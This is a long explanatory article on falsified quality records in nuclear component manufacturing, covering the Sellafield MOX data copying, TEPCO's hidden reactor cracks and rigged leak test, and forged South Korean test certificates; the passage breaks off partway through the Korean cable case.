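# Falsified quality records in nuclear component manufacturing and how they were exposed

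## How quality records stand in for testing in nuclear manufacturing

Quality records in nuclear manufacturing document how a factory made, inspected and tested each part of a nuclear plant. The records for one part make up its manufacturing file. Plant owners and regulators rely on this file to decide whether the part may go into a reactor, and they return to it, sometimes decades later, when they have doubts about the steel. Since 1999, investigators in Britain, Japan, South Korea and France have found copied, forged or edited quality records. Many of these had already passed several rounds of checking, partly because inspectors can retest little of the work that goes into the heaviest parts once it is done.

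### From ingot to reactor

A steam generator is a heat exchanger, about twenty metres tall and four metres across, in which hot water from the reactor boils water in a separate circuit. Its lower shell is a thick steel ring that forms part of the outer wall.

The ring starts as an ingot, a block of steel cast in a mould. The steelmaker analyses a sample of the liquid metal, records the chemistry and gives the batch a heat number, which stays with the part from then on. Ingots for the largest parts weigh up to 160 tonnes. As a block this large cools, carbon moves out of the solidifying steel into the metal that is still liquid, so the steel that sets last holds the most carbon. Thierry Charles, deputy head of IRSN, the institute that then advised the French nuclear regulator, explained this effect, called carbon segregation, in OPECST's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, sur le contrôle des équipements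 sous pression* (2016), the transcript of a hearing before the French parliament's science and technology office. Steel with too much carbon is less tough, meaning that a crack spreads through it more easily.

Carbon-rich steel and impurities gather at the top of the ingot, and the forge removes most of them by cropping, which means cutting off that end before shaping the rest. The cut can be large; for one shell discussed at the hearing, the forge had to remove 22 percent. Forge workers record how much they cut off. The forge then scraps the offcut, and nobody can tell from the shape of the finished ring how big it was.

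A press then works the hot steel into a ring while the operators log temperatures and steps. Next, the ring goes through a furnace for heat treatment and cools at a controlled rate, which largely determines its strength and toughness. The furnace crew keeps a chart of temperature against time. Appendix B to Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations classes heat treatment, like welding, as a "special process" that qualified people must carry out using a qualified procedure. More generally, Appendix B requires manufacturers to monitor the method, the equipment and the people when nobody can inspect the work in the finished product.

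No one measures how the steel behaves until this stage. The forge makes the ring slightly longer than needed, cuts off the surplus and machines it into small samples. A laboratory stretches some of them until they snap. It notches others and breaks them with a swinging hammer, and the machine shows the impact energy, which is how many joules each sample absorbed. A low value means brittle steel, and the French rules for new reactor parts set a minimum of 60 joules. The reading on the machine, or the technician's first note of it, is the source data. It is then copied into a test report, and from there into the part's certificate.

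Even an accurate certificate does not show that every part of a component was tested. Older French rules required samples only from fixed acceptance zones. Pierre-Franck Chevet, then chair of the French regulator, ASN, told the OPECST hearing that manufacturing codes were much the same worldwide and did not require tests in the places where high carbon was later found.

The forge keeps an internal manufacturing file and sends a submitted file to its customer. The facts in the two should agree. The customer welds the ring into a steam generator and fills the vessel with water at high pressure to check that it holds. In France, the steam generator then needed a test certificate from the regulator, ASN, before it could enter service. ASN based the certificate on a review, several inspections and the pressure test result. For American plants, Appendix B also requires the documents to be at the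 site before anyone installs the part.

### What nobody can test afterwards

To judge whether a part could break, engineers need to know the loads on it, the flaws in it and the properties of its steel. They can calculate the loads. Charles gave the example of a pump that starts by accident during a shutdown and drives water at around 120 °C into the bottom of a steam generator that has already cooled. Engineers can look for flaws from outside the part, for instance with ultrasound.

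The steel is harder to check, because measuring its toughness means cutting a sample out of the reactor and breaking it. Charles compared this to a biopsy and said it was not possible. Inspectors can measure carbon on the outer surface of some parts, but this only hints at the carbon content deeper in the wall and doesn't measure toughness. The alternative is to make another part in the same way and destroy that one. The manufacturer Areva and the utility EDF did this to establish the properties of the top and bottom of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville, in Normandy. They used three sacrificial parts and ran more than 1,600 mechanical tests, which according to EDF was more than the industry had run to validate its design code when it built France's existing reactors.

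The manufacturing file matters more for reactor vessels and steam generators, because the French safety case assumes that these parts do not fail (*exclusion de rupture*). Engineers do not analyse the accident that would follow if one broke, so the rules require exceptional quality in design, manufacture and monitoring. The safety case therefore depends on the steel itself, and most of the evidence about the steel is in the manufacturing file.

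American nuclear regulations also rely on controlling and documenting the manufacturing process when testing the product is not enough. Part 21, published in the eCFR as *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, lets a plant buy ordinary "commercial grade" items and verify their important characteristics after delivery. But if an item needs checks during manufacture because a critical characteristic cannot be verified later, it must come from a supplier with an Appendix B quality programme.

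### Who checks, and what they look at

The manufacturer checks first. Appendix B requires that its inspectors did not do the work they inspect, and that its quality staff have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems. The customer then assesses the manufacturer, inspects at the factory and examines the goods on delivery. An independent inspection body checks pressure equipment against the design code. In the United States, an Authorized Nuclear Inspector, who works for an outside agency, often an insurer, countersigns the manufacturer's data report. The regulator oversees all of these parties.

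Some of this checking is direct. A contract can include hold points, where work stops until the customer's representative has watched or inspected. Someone standing beside the impact machine sees the source data. But nobody witnesses everything, and for the rest each party mostly reads what the party below it has written. The forge's quality department reads the laboratory's report, the customer reads the submitted file, and the inspection body and the regulator read that file or a summary of it.

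This kind of review is good at catching visible errors, such as a missing signature, a value under the limit or a heat number that does not match, but it often misses a wrong value that looks plausible. Adding reviewers does not help much, since four people who read the same invented result of 80 joules will all accept it.

Regulators may rely on other people's evaluations even when they know that the files are unreliable. In March 2019, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent five days at the Le Creusot forge in Burgundy, where an audit had found irregular files, some of them for parts in American reactors. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of AREVA NP Creusot Forge* (2019) explains that Framatome, which by then owned the forge, had evaluated the irregularities under contract to the previous owner. The inspectors sampled Framatome's reports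 and supporting documents, and considered ASN's conclusions about the forge's corrective actions. They found reasonable assurance that the parts would perform their function. That may well be right, but they based the finding on other people's evaluations and made no new measurements of the steel.

Chevet told the OPECST hearing that Areva's checks on the forge, EDF's checks on Areva and ASN's own checks had all failed to detect what looked like falsification. He was not sure that they could detect it unless they changed.

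### The duty to record and report deviations

A deviation is a departure from a specification, procedure or code, and any forge produces some. The rules require the manufacturer to record each deviation so that someone with the authority can accept the part, reject it or order a repair.

Appendix B, which dates from 1970, sets rules for a manufacturer's internal quality system. The manufacturer must identify and document any nonconforming part, keep it apart from good stock and notify the affected organisations. If the problem is serious, the manufacturer must also find the cause and act to prevent a repeat. Each inspection or test record must name the inspector or the person who recorded the data, and give the type of observation, the result, whether the result was acceptable and any action taken to address deficiencies. Honest records that met this standard would let a stranger reconstruct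 most of the shell's history.

Part 21 governs what suppliers must report about deviations. A supplier that finds one has 60 days to work out whether it could create a "substantial safety hazard", roughly a loss of function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. If the evaluation will take longer, the supplier must send the NRC an interim report. A deviation that could create such a hazard counts as a "defect". The supplier must then tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of the evaluation, and that person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 to follow up in writing. A forge that doesn't know enough about the loads on its part to make the evaluation must tell the buyer within five working days, and the buyer makes it instead. Directors who knowingly fail to report face civil penalties, and wilful violations can be crimes. The NRC inspectors at Le Creusot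 noted that the duty continues after the contract ends, so a supplier that discovers an old deviation must still evaluate it or inform the buyer.

The weak point is that the 60 days start at "discovery", which the eCFR text defines as the completion of the document that first identifies the deviation. If nobody at the forge writes that document, the 60 days never begin. The forge has broken Appendix B, but the customer cannot tell from the submitted file. Suppliers also need to keep their evaluations for only five years, while a steam generator may run for decades.

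The American requirements may soon loosen for some builders. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B, which it described as an internationally aligned framework that would support a more flexible supply chain (NRC, 2026). Under this "Appendix T", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, quality requirements would depend on how much a part matters to safety, and the agency could drop its oversight of suppliers and vendors where appropriate. That oversight presumably includes inspections like the one at Le Creusot. The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules that the NRC had finalised under the same presidential order. Appendix B would still apply to everyone who does not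 choose the alternative.

### Five faults in a record

Faults in a manufacturing file differ in what they imply about the people involved and in how an investigator would find them. The word "falsification" is therefore more useful when it refers to only some of these faults, though people tend to use it for all of them.

The technician who tests the shell's samples might read 89 joules and type 98. Honest errors like this can make a part look either better or worse than it is.

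A forge might crop only 15 percent of an ingot when the procedure calls for 22, note this in its internal file, decide that the ring made from it is acceptable and not tell the customer. This is an undeclared deviation, and anyone who can compare the internal file with the submitted one has a good chance of spotting it. An omission occurs when a required entry is missing. If the furnace chart for one night is missing, the heat treatment may still have been perfect, but nobody can show that it was.

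A falsified record misstates what someone did or measured. For example, a test machine may show 48 joules while the submitted file lists 72, or the file may describe a test that never took place. Comparing two files may not be enough to detect this, because both may contain the false figure, so the investigator needs the source data.

A curated record, in which every entry is true but some results are left out, is the hardest kind to detect. Suppose three samples fall short of 60 joules, the laboratory cuts three more from steel a few centimetres away, those pass, and the forge reports only the second set. Codes permit retests in some circumstances, so the second set may be legitimate, but omitting the first misleads the reader. Checking the reported numbers against the testing machine's data will not reveal the omission, because they match. An investigator has to find out how many tests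 the laboratory ran.

One file can contain several of these faults. A forge that doesn't disclose a short crop may later write "22 percent" in the submitted file, which makes the undeclared deviation a falsified record as well. At the OPECST hearing, Chevet insisted that failing to inform a customer and producing documents that resemble falsifications were different kinds of act, though both were unacceptable.

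None of the five establishes whether the part is safe. Designers leave margins, so a part can miss its specification and still be safe, and a technician can invent a result for good steel just to avoid a tedious test. Rémy Catteau, who headed ASN's work on pressure equipment, told the same hearing that some of the irregular files from Le Creusot concealed no deviation, while others raised serious safety questions. Engineers therefore have to assess each part separately from its paperwork.

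A false entry does harm even if the steel turns out to be sound. The forge that recorded 48 joules as 72 took a decision that belonged to the customer and the regulator. It also used up some of the safety margin, which the plant's operator went on counting as available. And once a reader knows that one figure in a file is invented, the true figures lose much of their value, because the reader cannot tell which they are. ASN took the same view in 2016, when it suspended the certificate for a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant because the forge had not made the lower shell in the way the submitted file described. ASN did this before anyone had established whether the steel was good enough, and stated that it would never have issued the certificate had it known how the shell was made.

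## Copied fuel measurements and concealed reactor cracks, 1999 to 2007

Two scandals over falsified records shook Japan's nuclear programme, though most of the hardware involved was probably sound. In 1999 workers at Sellafield, in north-west England, copied old measurements into the records of fuel for a Japanese power plant. In 2002 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, admitted that it had been hiding cracks in its reactors from the government since the 1980s. Sellafield's operator and TEPCO each at first denied at least part of what had happened, and the people who should have checked accepted the denials for longer than the evidence justified.

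### Two measurements of the same pellets

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, made the Sellafield fuel in a small pilot plant. The fuel was mixed oxide (MOX), which contains plutonium and uranium. The plant pressed powder into pellets about a centimetre across, fired them in a furnace, ground them to size and loaded them into metal tubes. A pellet that is too wide will not fit into its tube, while one that is too narrow can move around, and the tube may collapse. The customer, Kansai Electric Power Company, allowed the diameter to vary by only 0.0125 millimetres either way.

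The plant checked pellet diameter twice, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, an April 2000 briefing for British legislators. A laser gauge measured every pellet at three points, and the plant rejected any that fell outside the limits. After a visual inspection, workers measured about 5 percent of the remaining pellets by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet, a second check that the customer had specified as extra assurance. Each batch held 3,000 to 4,000 pellets, so workers had to measure some 200 pellets and type about 600 numbers per batch.

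Some workers skipped the manual check. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* (2012) describes how they took the spreadsheet from an earlier lot and changed the lot and batch numbers to make it look like a new set of results. The typed numbers seem to have been the only record of the check, so a reviewer had no instrument log to compare them with.

Britain's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), published its report on the affair on 18 February 2000. The NII found that four of the plant's five shifts had some involvement in the falsification, which "could not have occurred had there been a proper safety culture". It could not establish a motive. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, quoted the report's list of contributing factors: poor ergonomic design, the tedium of the job and a data logging system that was easy to manipulate.

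Kansai Electric's own investigation found wording in the plant's instruction manual that may explain more. The manual called the laser measurement "the total pellet inspection" and the measurement by hand an "additional inspection", terms that Kansai Electric thought invited misunderstanding. A worker who took them literally could easily have decided that the second check made no difference. *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) describes this finding. It was published by Green Action, a Kyoto group campaigning against the fuel, but it draws on reports by Kansai Electric and German inspectors that went further into the plant's history than the NII did.

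Several outside bodies had looked at the plant without catching the copying. The NII gave the fuel's quality assurance low priority because it saw this as a matter between BNFL and its customers. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which was supplying the fuel to Kansai Electric, inspected the plant in 1995 and noticed that workers entered the sample measurements by hand. BNFL explained that plutonium contamination prevented it from running cables into the sealed glove boxes. Mitsubishi also told Kansai Electric that the plant had trouble making pellets of consistent diameter, and the utility took no further action. The German inspection body TÜV found nine deficiencies in the final data for some fuel made for a German reactor but, according to Green Action, did not notice that someone had copied the density data for two lots.

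### Finding the copied lots

On 20 August 1999 a member of the plant's quality control team noticed that the data for successive lots looked alike. This person was a contractor from an employment agency. The NII's report omitted this, but a minister confirmed it a year later in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament. Plant managers learned of the similarity five days after it was noticed. On 3 September one process worker admitted falsifying data, and another said he had known about it.

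Repeated readings are good evidence of copying because measurements vary. If two genuine readings from different pellets agreed to the last digit one time in ten, two lots would match on about 60 of their 600 rows by chance, so that many matches would mean very little. But a run of ten matches from any given starting point would happen by chance only once in ten billion tries. Pellets cluster around the target size, so chance matches are probably more common than one in ten. Even so, a long run of identical numbers in the same order is very hard to explain except by copying.

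BNFL first estimated that 11 lots were affected, and its internal investigation soon raised that to 22, as The Independent reported. The count rose to 31 in the NII's report, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000).

The NII relied mainly on a statistical analysis, designed by government statisticians, of all 392 lots meant for Kansai Electric's Takahama plant. The analysis missed at least one falsified lot, P814, for which someone had copied a large section of one spreadsheet into a different position in another. The NII admitted that its method could not detect this kind of copying. The statisticians presumably compared the lots row by row, so a block copied 50 rows further down, for example, would look like ordinary data.

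An analyst can avoid the problem by comparing the two lists at every offset, but must then require longer matching runs. With 392 lots of 600 readings, there are about 27 billion places where a match could start. On the one-in-ten assumption, two or three runs of ten would occur by chance, but a run of twenty would be almost impossible.

Kansai Electric also compared the manual readings with the laser readings. Workers had taken the manual sample from pellets that the laser had already measured, so the two sets should have had roughly the same distribution. The utility picked out the 16 lots where they differed most. In some, the manual readings were more widely spread, and in others they had peaks that the laser data lacked. This mismatch doesn't prove that anyone copied data. The two checks may have measured different parts of the pellet, because BNFL and its customers had agreed in 1995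 to move the laser's three measuring points to within two millimetres of the pellet's middle.

Kansai Electric reported a second kind of manipulation. When a pellet failed the manual check, workers turned it 90 degrees and looked for a diameter that passed. The numbers they typed in were real but selectively chosen measurements, so a search for repeated values would not have found this practice.

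### What BNFL told its customer

Two armed ships carrying the first consignment of fuel for Japan had left Europe on 21 July, a month before anyone raised the alarm. BNFL informed the NII and Mitsubishi on 10 September, the day The Independent told BNFL it planned to publish the story. According to Hansard (2000), BNFL also told the NII that it was investigating whether the problem affected fuel already on its way.

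Public reports expressed no such doubt about the fuel already shipped. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the problem concerned pellets for a later shipment and that none of the fuel at sea was affected. Some weeks later, the magazine's *BNFL starts again* reported that an investigation had shown that the shipped fuel had undergone all the correct safety checks.

The NII was already less sure. On 21 September it wrote to the Japanese embassy that the data for the fuel at sea contained "unusual" results, and on 8 November it confirmed that two fuel assemblies with suspect data were in Japan. According to The Japan Times' *Kepco may cut off MOX supplier* (1999), Kansai Electric still insisted that nobody had falsified anything, even after anti-nuclear campaigners pointed to statistical anomalies in BNFL's figures. The campaigners had much less data than the NII or the utility.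 Their analysis suggested that workers had also altered readings to fit the specification, and for some patterns they estimated less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of an innocent explanation, according to Greenpeace's *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel should* (2000).

Green Action and another Japanese group went to court to stop Kansai Electric from loading the fuel. On 15 December, two days before the ruling, BNFL admitted that lot P814 was irregular too. But a BNFL spokesman told edie, an environmental news site, that the newly found duplicates were not falsification, because the data repeated "a lot less often" than in the lots known to be false. The next day the NII told the Japanese government that four of the eight assemblies in Japan were now under suspicion. Kansai Electric withdrew its application to use the fuel. According to The Japan Times' *MOX OK with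 Kepco, scandal or no* (2000), the company conceded in March that it had made no rigorous, independent check and had trusted BNFL too much.

The campaigners were right about the shipped fuel when the utility, which had far better access, was wrong. The evidence is weaker for their larger claim that managers in effect sanctioned the falsification because the plant couldn't make pellets to specification. Kansai Electric and TÜV found that BNFL struggled to meet the tolerances, which gives managers a possible motive, but no direct evidence connects these difficulties to the copied spreadsheets.

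### Was the fuel safe?

The NII concluded that the fuel was safe because the laser had measured every pellet. Ministers had told Parliament the same thing on 15 December 1999 (Hansard, 1999), the day BNFL admitted that its earlier assurances were wrong.

The argument is reasonable but has two weak points. First, Greenpeace listed seven lots that had passed the laser and then failed the manual check, so the manual check sometimes found things that the laser did not. The NII replied that the two checks differed by nature and need not agree, which is true but is also the reason for having a second check. Second, the NII's report described the laser as measuring along the pellet's length, and the inspectors learned only afterwards that BNFL had moved the measuring points towards the middle. They then said that this made no difference to safety.

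Kansai Electric's fuel would probably have worked, although BNFL's records were falsified for a check that the company had taught its workers to regard as an extra. A minister told Parliament that BNFL fuel with the same kind of gap in its records had run satisfactorily in a German reactor since 1997 (Hansard, 2000). In that case, someone had accidentally deleted a set of acceptable readings and filled the gap with data from an earlier lot. The German operator still shut the reactor down and replaced the fuel. Kansai Electric never used its fuel. BNFL agreed in July 2000 to take it back, and paid £40 million in compensation, according to Nuclear Engineering International. BNFL also dismissed at least four process workers, and its chief executive left.

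### Cracks that appeared only in the English report

TEPCO's false records were about its own reactors, and most involved the core shroud, a stainless steel cylinder around the reactor core that guides the flow of cooling water. When shrouds began to crack in reactors designed by General Electric (GE) elsewhere, Japanese operators agreed with the government to inspect theirs voluntarily, and TEPCO hired GE for the inspections. GE's inspectors reported to TEPCO, which then decided what to tell the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, the regulator at the time.

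TEPCO eventually listed 29 suspect cases at its three nuclear plants and accepted that it had acted improperly in 16. Its *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)* describes those 16 one by one. At six reactors, the English version of the inspection report mentioned cracks or signs of cracks in the shroud, and the Japanese version did not. The discrepancy resembles the one between a forge's internal and submitted files, and the use of two languages helped hide it.

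Comparing the two versions would have exposed most of these omissions, but not those at unit 2 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 1998 the ministry received an anonymous tip about cracks there and sent inspectors. TEPCO deleted the cracks from its report and asked for them to be deleted from the English version too, so that the two would agree. The old shroud stood on a temporary support, and staff used a metal plate at its base to hide the cracks from the inspectors.

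Other cases involved false dates. TEPCO found cracks in a pipe at Fukushima Daiichi 1 in September 1996 and told the ministry that it had found them in November. It described the cracks accurately, but the false date hid the fact that it had known about them for two months without reporting them.

Some repairs went unrecorded too. TEPCO had no record of welding three cracks in a steam dryer, which removes droplets from the steam before it leaves the reactor vessel, although divers or remote tools must have done the work under water. After finding a crack in a cooling-water sprayer in 1993, staff fitted four clamps and painted them black to hide them. At the nearby Fukushima Daini plant, TEPCO asked GE for data sheets giving 1995 as the date of repairs made in 1993.

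The contractors knew about much of this. In 1997 GE proposed mentioning signs of cracking at Fukushima Daini 3 in its report, but TEPCO declined. According to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*, Hitachi deleted mention of a crack from a 1992 report at TEPCO's request, and its spokesman said a senior official had agreed because TEPCO was a client.

In its preliminary findings, the government's nuclear safety agency thought that six of the 29 cases might involve a failure to meet technical requirements. Five involved neglect or falsification of inspection results, and four involved a poor attitude to safety. The agency found no problem with the other 14, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion between TEPCO and GE, according to The Japan Times. TEPCO considered some of the cases harmless, including one about a lost set of Allen wrenches.

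### The containment leak test

A month after the cracks became public, news came out that TEPCO had also rigged a leak test of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi 1. The containment is the sealed vessel that should hold radioactive gas in after an accident. Engineers test it by filling it with air and measuring how quickly the air escapes. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* describes how TEPCO pumped in compressed air to replace what was leaking out, so that the vessel would pass. The government suspended the reactor's operation for 12 months.

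Someone who checked the test report against the instruments would have found nothing wrong, because the people who rigged the test had made the instruments give those readings. To detect the rigging, an inspector would have had to watch the air lines or repeat the test under independent control.

Adding air to pass the containment leak test was also harder to excuse than hiding the cracks. TEPCO's engineers could argue, often correctly, that a crack in a shroud was harmless, but a containment that needs extra air to pass a leak test has not been shown to work.

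### Two years from letter to announcement

On 3 July 2000 a GE inspector wrote to the ministry with an allegation about the cracked steam dryer at Fukushima Daiichi 1, giving his real name and address. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, he also reported that someone had edited a video tape to hide the repair.

The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check the allegations about the 1989 inspection. TEPCO answered within hours that it could not confirm them, informed sources told The Japan Times. TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* gives 5 July as the date of its written reply. By either account, the company replied within about a day.

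In September government inspectors visited the reactor and found nothing. One explanation, which Modern Power Systems attributed to unnamed sources, was that TEPCO had destroyed its inspection records and repaired the equipment. GE still had copies of such records, but the ministry did not ask for them.

On 25 December the ministry sent TEPCO a formal written request and enclosed documents from the informant, an employee of a TEPCO contractor. The Japan Times reported that the documents carried his signature and that notes of his conversations with officials also named him. This revealed his identity to TEPCO, although government policy required officials to conceal it.

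In January 2001 a new body within the reorganised ministry, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over the case. For most of that year it exchanged letters with TEPCO. In June it suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information about the dryer, which left the accused company in charge of gathering the evidence. GE replied that the man who had led the job had since left. According to one source in Japan, the government did not put the allegations to GE directly until November 2001.

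TEPCO went on misreporting. It confirmed cracks in the shroud at Fukushima Daini 3 in May 2001 but told the government that it had found them on 6 July. In October 2001 the government asked operators about their plans for shroud inspections, and TEPCO's answers left out signs of cracks that it had already found at three reactors. By then it had been under investigation for more than a year for falsifying inspection records.

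The investigation moved faster once GE was involved. In March 2002 the legal departments of GE and TEPCO agreed to investigate together. In May GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases and that NISA had asked GE for details. TEPCO first described the additional cases to NISA on 7 August. On 29 August NISA announced all 29 cases and said they had no serious effect on safety.

TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, along with an executive vice-president and two senior advisers. The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reported that the government had ordered other nuclear companies to check their plants. Within a month, three more operators had admitted to unreported or concealed cracks. Hitachi and Toshiba had carried out some of the newly disclosed inspections, so GE's files alone would not have revealed them. TEPCO shut its reactors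 for inspection in stages, and in 2003 all 17 were out of service for a time, according to TokyoProgressive, an activist site.

### The regulator's defence

NISA said the delay arose because it had needed time to protect the informant and had not known whether it had the right to investigate. According to Modern Power Systems, the ministry also denied a cover-up and said it could not go public before looking into the claims.

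The point about legal powers is partly right, because the inspections were voluntary and it was unclear what TEPCO had to report. But the ministry had sent inspectors to the reactor in September 2000, and by December it was handling the case under an article of the nuclear regulation law on such reports, so it evidently believed it had some powers. The ministry was also right not to publish an untested accusation in the first weeks, but that cannot explain why it waited two years.

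The disclosure of the informant's name contradicts the claim about protecting him. The ministry could have asked GE for the inspection files of several reactors at once, which would have hidden the source and produced better evidence. Instead, a day after the date on the letter, it asked TEPCO about one component at one reactor. TEPCO learned from the question what the complaint was about and got a good idea of who might have made it.

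NISA deserves credit for pursuing the case. It stayed in touch with the informant, who told it about another unreported finding, and its request to GE helped reveal the rest. Otherwise, the complaint about the steam dryer might have remained unproven. But when NISA gave its assurance in August 2002 that the plants were safe, it relied on TEPCO's own calculations, according to Nuke Info Tokyo, the newsletter of an anti-nuclear group. NISA also gave that assurance before it found that six cases might breach technical requirements.

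A more recent case suggests that the handling of such reports has improved somewhat. In February 2025 someone used the reporting system of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, NISA's successor, to raise concerns about Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. The authority began meeting with the company in May, and Chubu Electric confirmed the misconduct in December, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center. The company had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at the site, according to Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*. Confirmation came ten months after the tip, compared with more than two years in the TEPCO case. France also later set up a protected channel for informants.

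### Did strict rules encourage concealment?

TEPCO's internal investigation blamed pressure to restart reactors on schedule. Staff felt a "strong sense of responsibility" to keep plants running and came to believe they need not report problems that did not affect safety, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

One explanation for this attitude is that the rules on cracks were too strict. Japan's technical standard set requirements for designing or modifying a plant but had no separate limits for one that had been running for twenty years. A small crack could therefore put a part in breach of the standard even if engineers could show that it would stay harmless for years. Reporting the crack might mean a repair and a longer shutdown, with no gain in safety that the staff could see.

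NISA was already preparing a rule that would let operators assess defects and keep reactors running if the safety margins were large enough. Japan changed the law at the end of 2002, and from October 2003 operators had to carry out the previously voluntary inspections and evaluate any cracks they found. Critics at Nuke Info Tokyo objected that the government was responding to a scandal about hidden cracks by permitting more of them, and said the aim was to cut maintenance costs at ageing plants.

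The strict rules probably explain some of the omissions. A company that expects to lose weeks of production for nothing if it files a report has an obvious reason not to file one. This explanation fits the large number of cases that NISA considered harmless and the spread of the practice to other operators, who worked under the same standard.

Much of the evidence suggests otherwise, however. Some of the cracks TEPCO concealed ran almost all the way around the shroud, and no sensible rule would have let an operator leave those unreported. The false dates hid how long TEPCO had known about cracks it later reported, and the leak test had nothing to do with cracks.

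Later disclosures weaken the explanation further. In 2006 it emerged that TEPCO had falsified cooling-water data at two plants in the 1980s, according to TokyoProgressive. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that in January 2007 the company admitted falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002 to pass compulsory government inspections. The three-year time limit for punishment had passed. The 2002 searches had been too narrow to find all this because the power companies' interim reports that November covered only three years of voluntary inspections.

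Sellafield offers a rough test of the same idea, because a customer there relaxed a strict limit. BNFL was rejecting many pellets under a German tolerance of 0.010 millimetres, and the customer's fuel contractor, Siemens, widened it to 0.013. Workers still copied data for the German fuel in 1996. In the one instance that BNFL explained, they were replacing readings that had already passed and copied data to avoid repeating tedious work, so the tolerance was not a factor.

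A rule that tolerates more cracking also depends on accurate records. To decide whether a reactor can run for another year, engineers need to know how long a crack is, when someone first saw it and how much it has grown since. TEPCO had omitted or falsified this information.

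## Forged test certificates in South Korea, 2012 to 2014

The documents forged in South Korea were test certificates from outside bodies, whereas BNFL and TEPCO falsified records of their own work. A test certificate is meant to give a buyer an independent assessment of a supplier's parts. Some suppliers forged certificates in the name of a body that had not tested the parts. In a more serious case, a testing firm helped alter another laboratory's results at the request of the utility buying the parts.

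The state-run utility Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) operates all the country's reactors, which numbered 23 at the time. Its sister company KEPCO E&C designs the plants and vets suppliers' certificates. The regulator is the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC).

### Certificates for fuses and fans

In November 2012 the government announced that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 components delivered between 2003 and 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates*. Most were fuses, switches and cooling fans. Securing Industry, a trade site, put the total value of the components at around $750,000, or less than $100 each. Later that month it reported that investigators had found another 900 parts. KHNP took the two most affected reactors, units 5 and 6 at Yonggwang, out of service while it replaced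 the parts.

These were commercial-grade parts, which need extra checks, known as "dedication", before a plant may use them for safety functions. According to Kim's 2015 master's thesis at Seoul National University, *Nuclear Procurement System*, plants came to rely on such parts because many manufacturers let their nuclear quality programmes lapse when reactor construction slowed. In South Korea, the supplier that won the contract sent the part to a certification body for testing, collected the certificate and delivered both to KHNP.

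KHNP therefore received the certificate from the supplier, the company that most needed a pass. A supplier could skip the test, write the certificate itself and put a real organisation's name on it. That organisation never received a sample or a fee, so it had no reason to suspect that the certificate existed. The forgers used the name of an overseas body, which made a chance discovery even less likely. KHNP accepted certificates from only twelve organisations worldwide, so it could have asked each for a yearly list of the certificates it had issued and compared the lists with its own files.

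Suppliers probably forged certificates to save time as much as money. According to Kim's thesis, only one Korean body could carry out dedication, which caused long waits, and KHNP's bidding process ran up to five weeks late without any extension of the delivery deadline. Each forged certificate covered only about $12,500 worth of goods on average, so a proper test might have taken much of the profit.

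In May 2013 a court in Gwangju jailed two KHNP engineers for taking bribes from companies that used forged certificates, and it also jailed four suppliers, according to Business Standard's *S Korea jails nuclear workers over bribe scandal* (2013). The government had described the parts as non-essential and the rest of the industry as sound.

### The cable test

Less than four weeks after the Gwangju sentences, the NSSC announced that someone had forged test results for safety-related control cables at four reactors, Shin Kori 1 and 2 and Shin Wolsong 1 and 2. Shin Kori 3 and 4, then under construction, had the same cable. Shin Kori 1 and 2 each had 90 of these cables, totalling about six kilometres per unit, which operated 68 valves inside the reactor building or carried signals showing the valves' positions to the control room. These figures come from *신고리 1, 2호기 재가동의 의의와 경위 및 향후 계획* (도,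 2014), an article by the head of the plant on the restart.

The cables have to work after a pipe break has filled the building with hot, radioactive steam, and they may be 40 years old when that happens. The test puts a sample through the whole of that history in order. 도 sets out the version that KHNP later used on the replacement cable:

1. The laboratory takes at least 3.05 metres of cable and measures the electrical resistance of its insulation, which must be at least one megohm (a million ohms) now and at each later measurement.
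2. It irradiates the sample for 40 hours, to a dose of 40 megarads, to reproduce the radiation of normal service.
3. It heats the sample for 326 hours to age it.
4. It irradiates the sample for another 200 hours to reproduce the radiation of an accident, for which the specified cumulative dose is 176 megarads.
5. It exposes the sample for five days to the conditions of a reactor coolant leak or a broken steam line.
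6. It bends the sample, applies a voltage to it under water and inspects it.

The early steps matter because heat and radiation harden insulation, making it more likely to crack and let moisture in. A sample that skips these steps is in effect new cable, so a pass shows little about how the cable would behave decades later.

### Who altered the report

The cable came from a Korean company, JS Cable. *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), published in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes Philip Andrews-Speed, an energy policy researcher at the National University of Singapore. By his account, KHNP decided in 2004 to buy such cable from a domestic supplier for the first time. JS Cable could not yet make cable to the specification, but it won the contract on condition that its cable met the standard.

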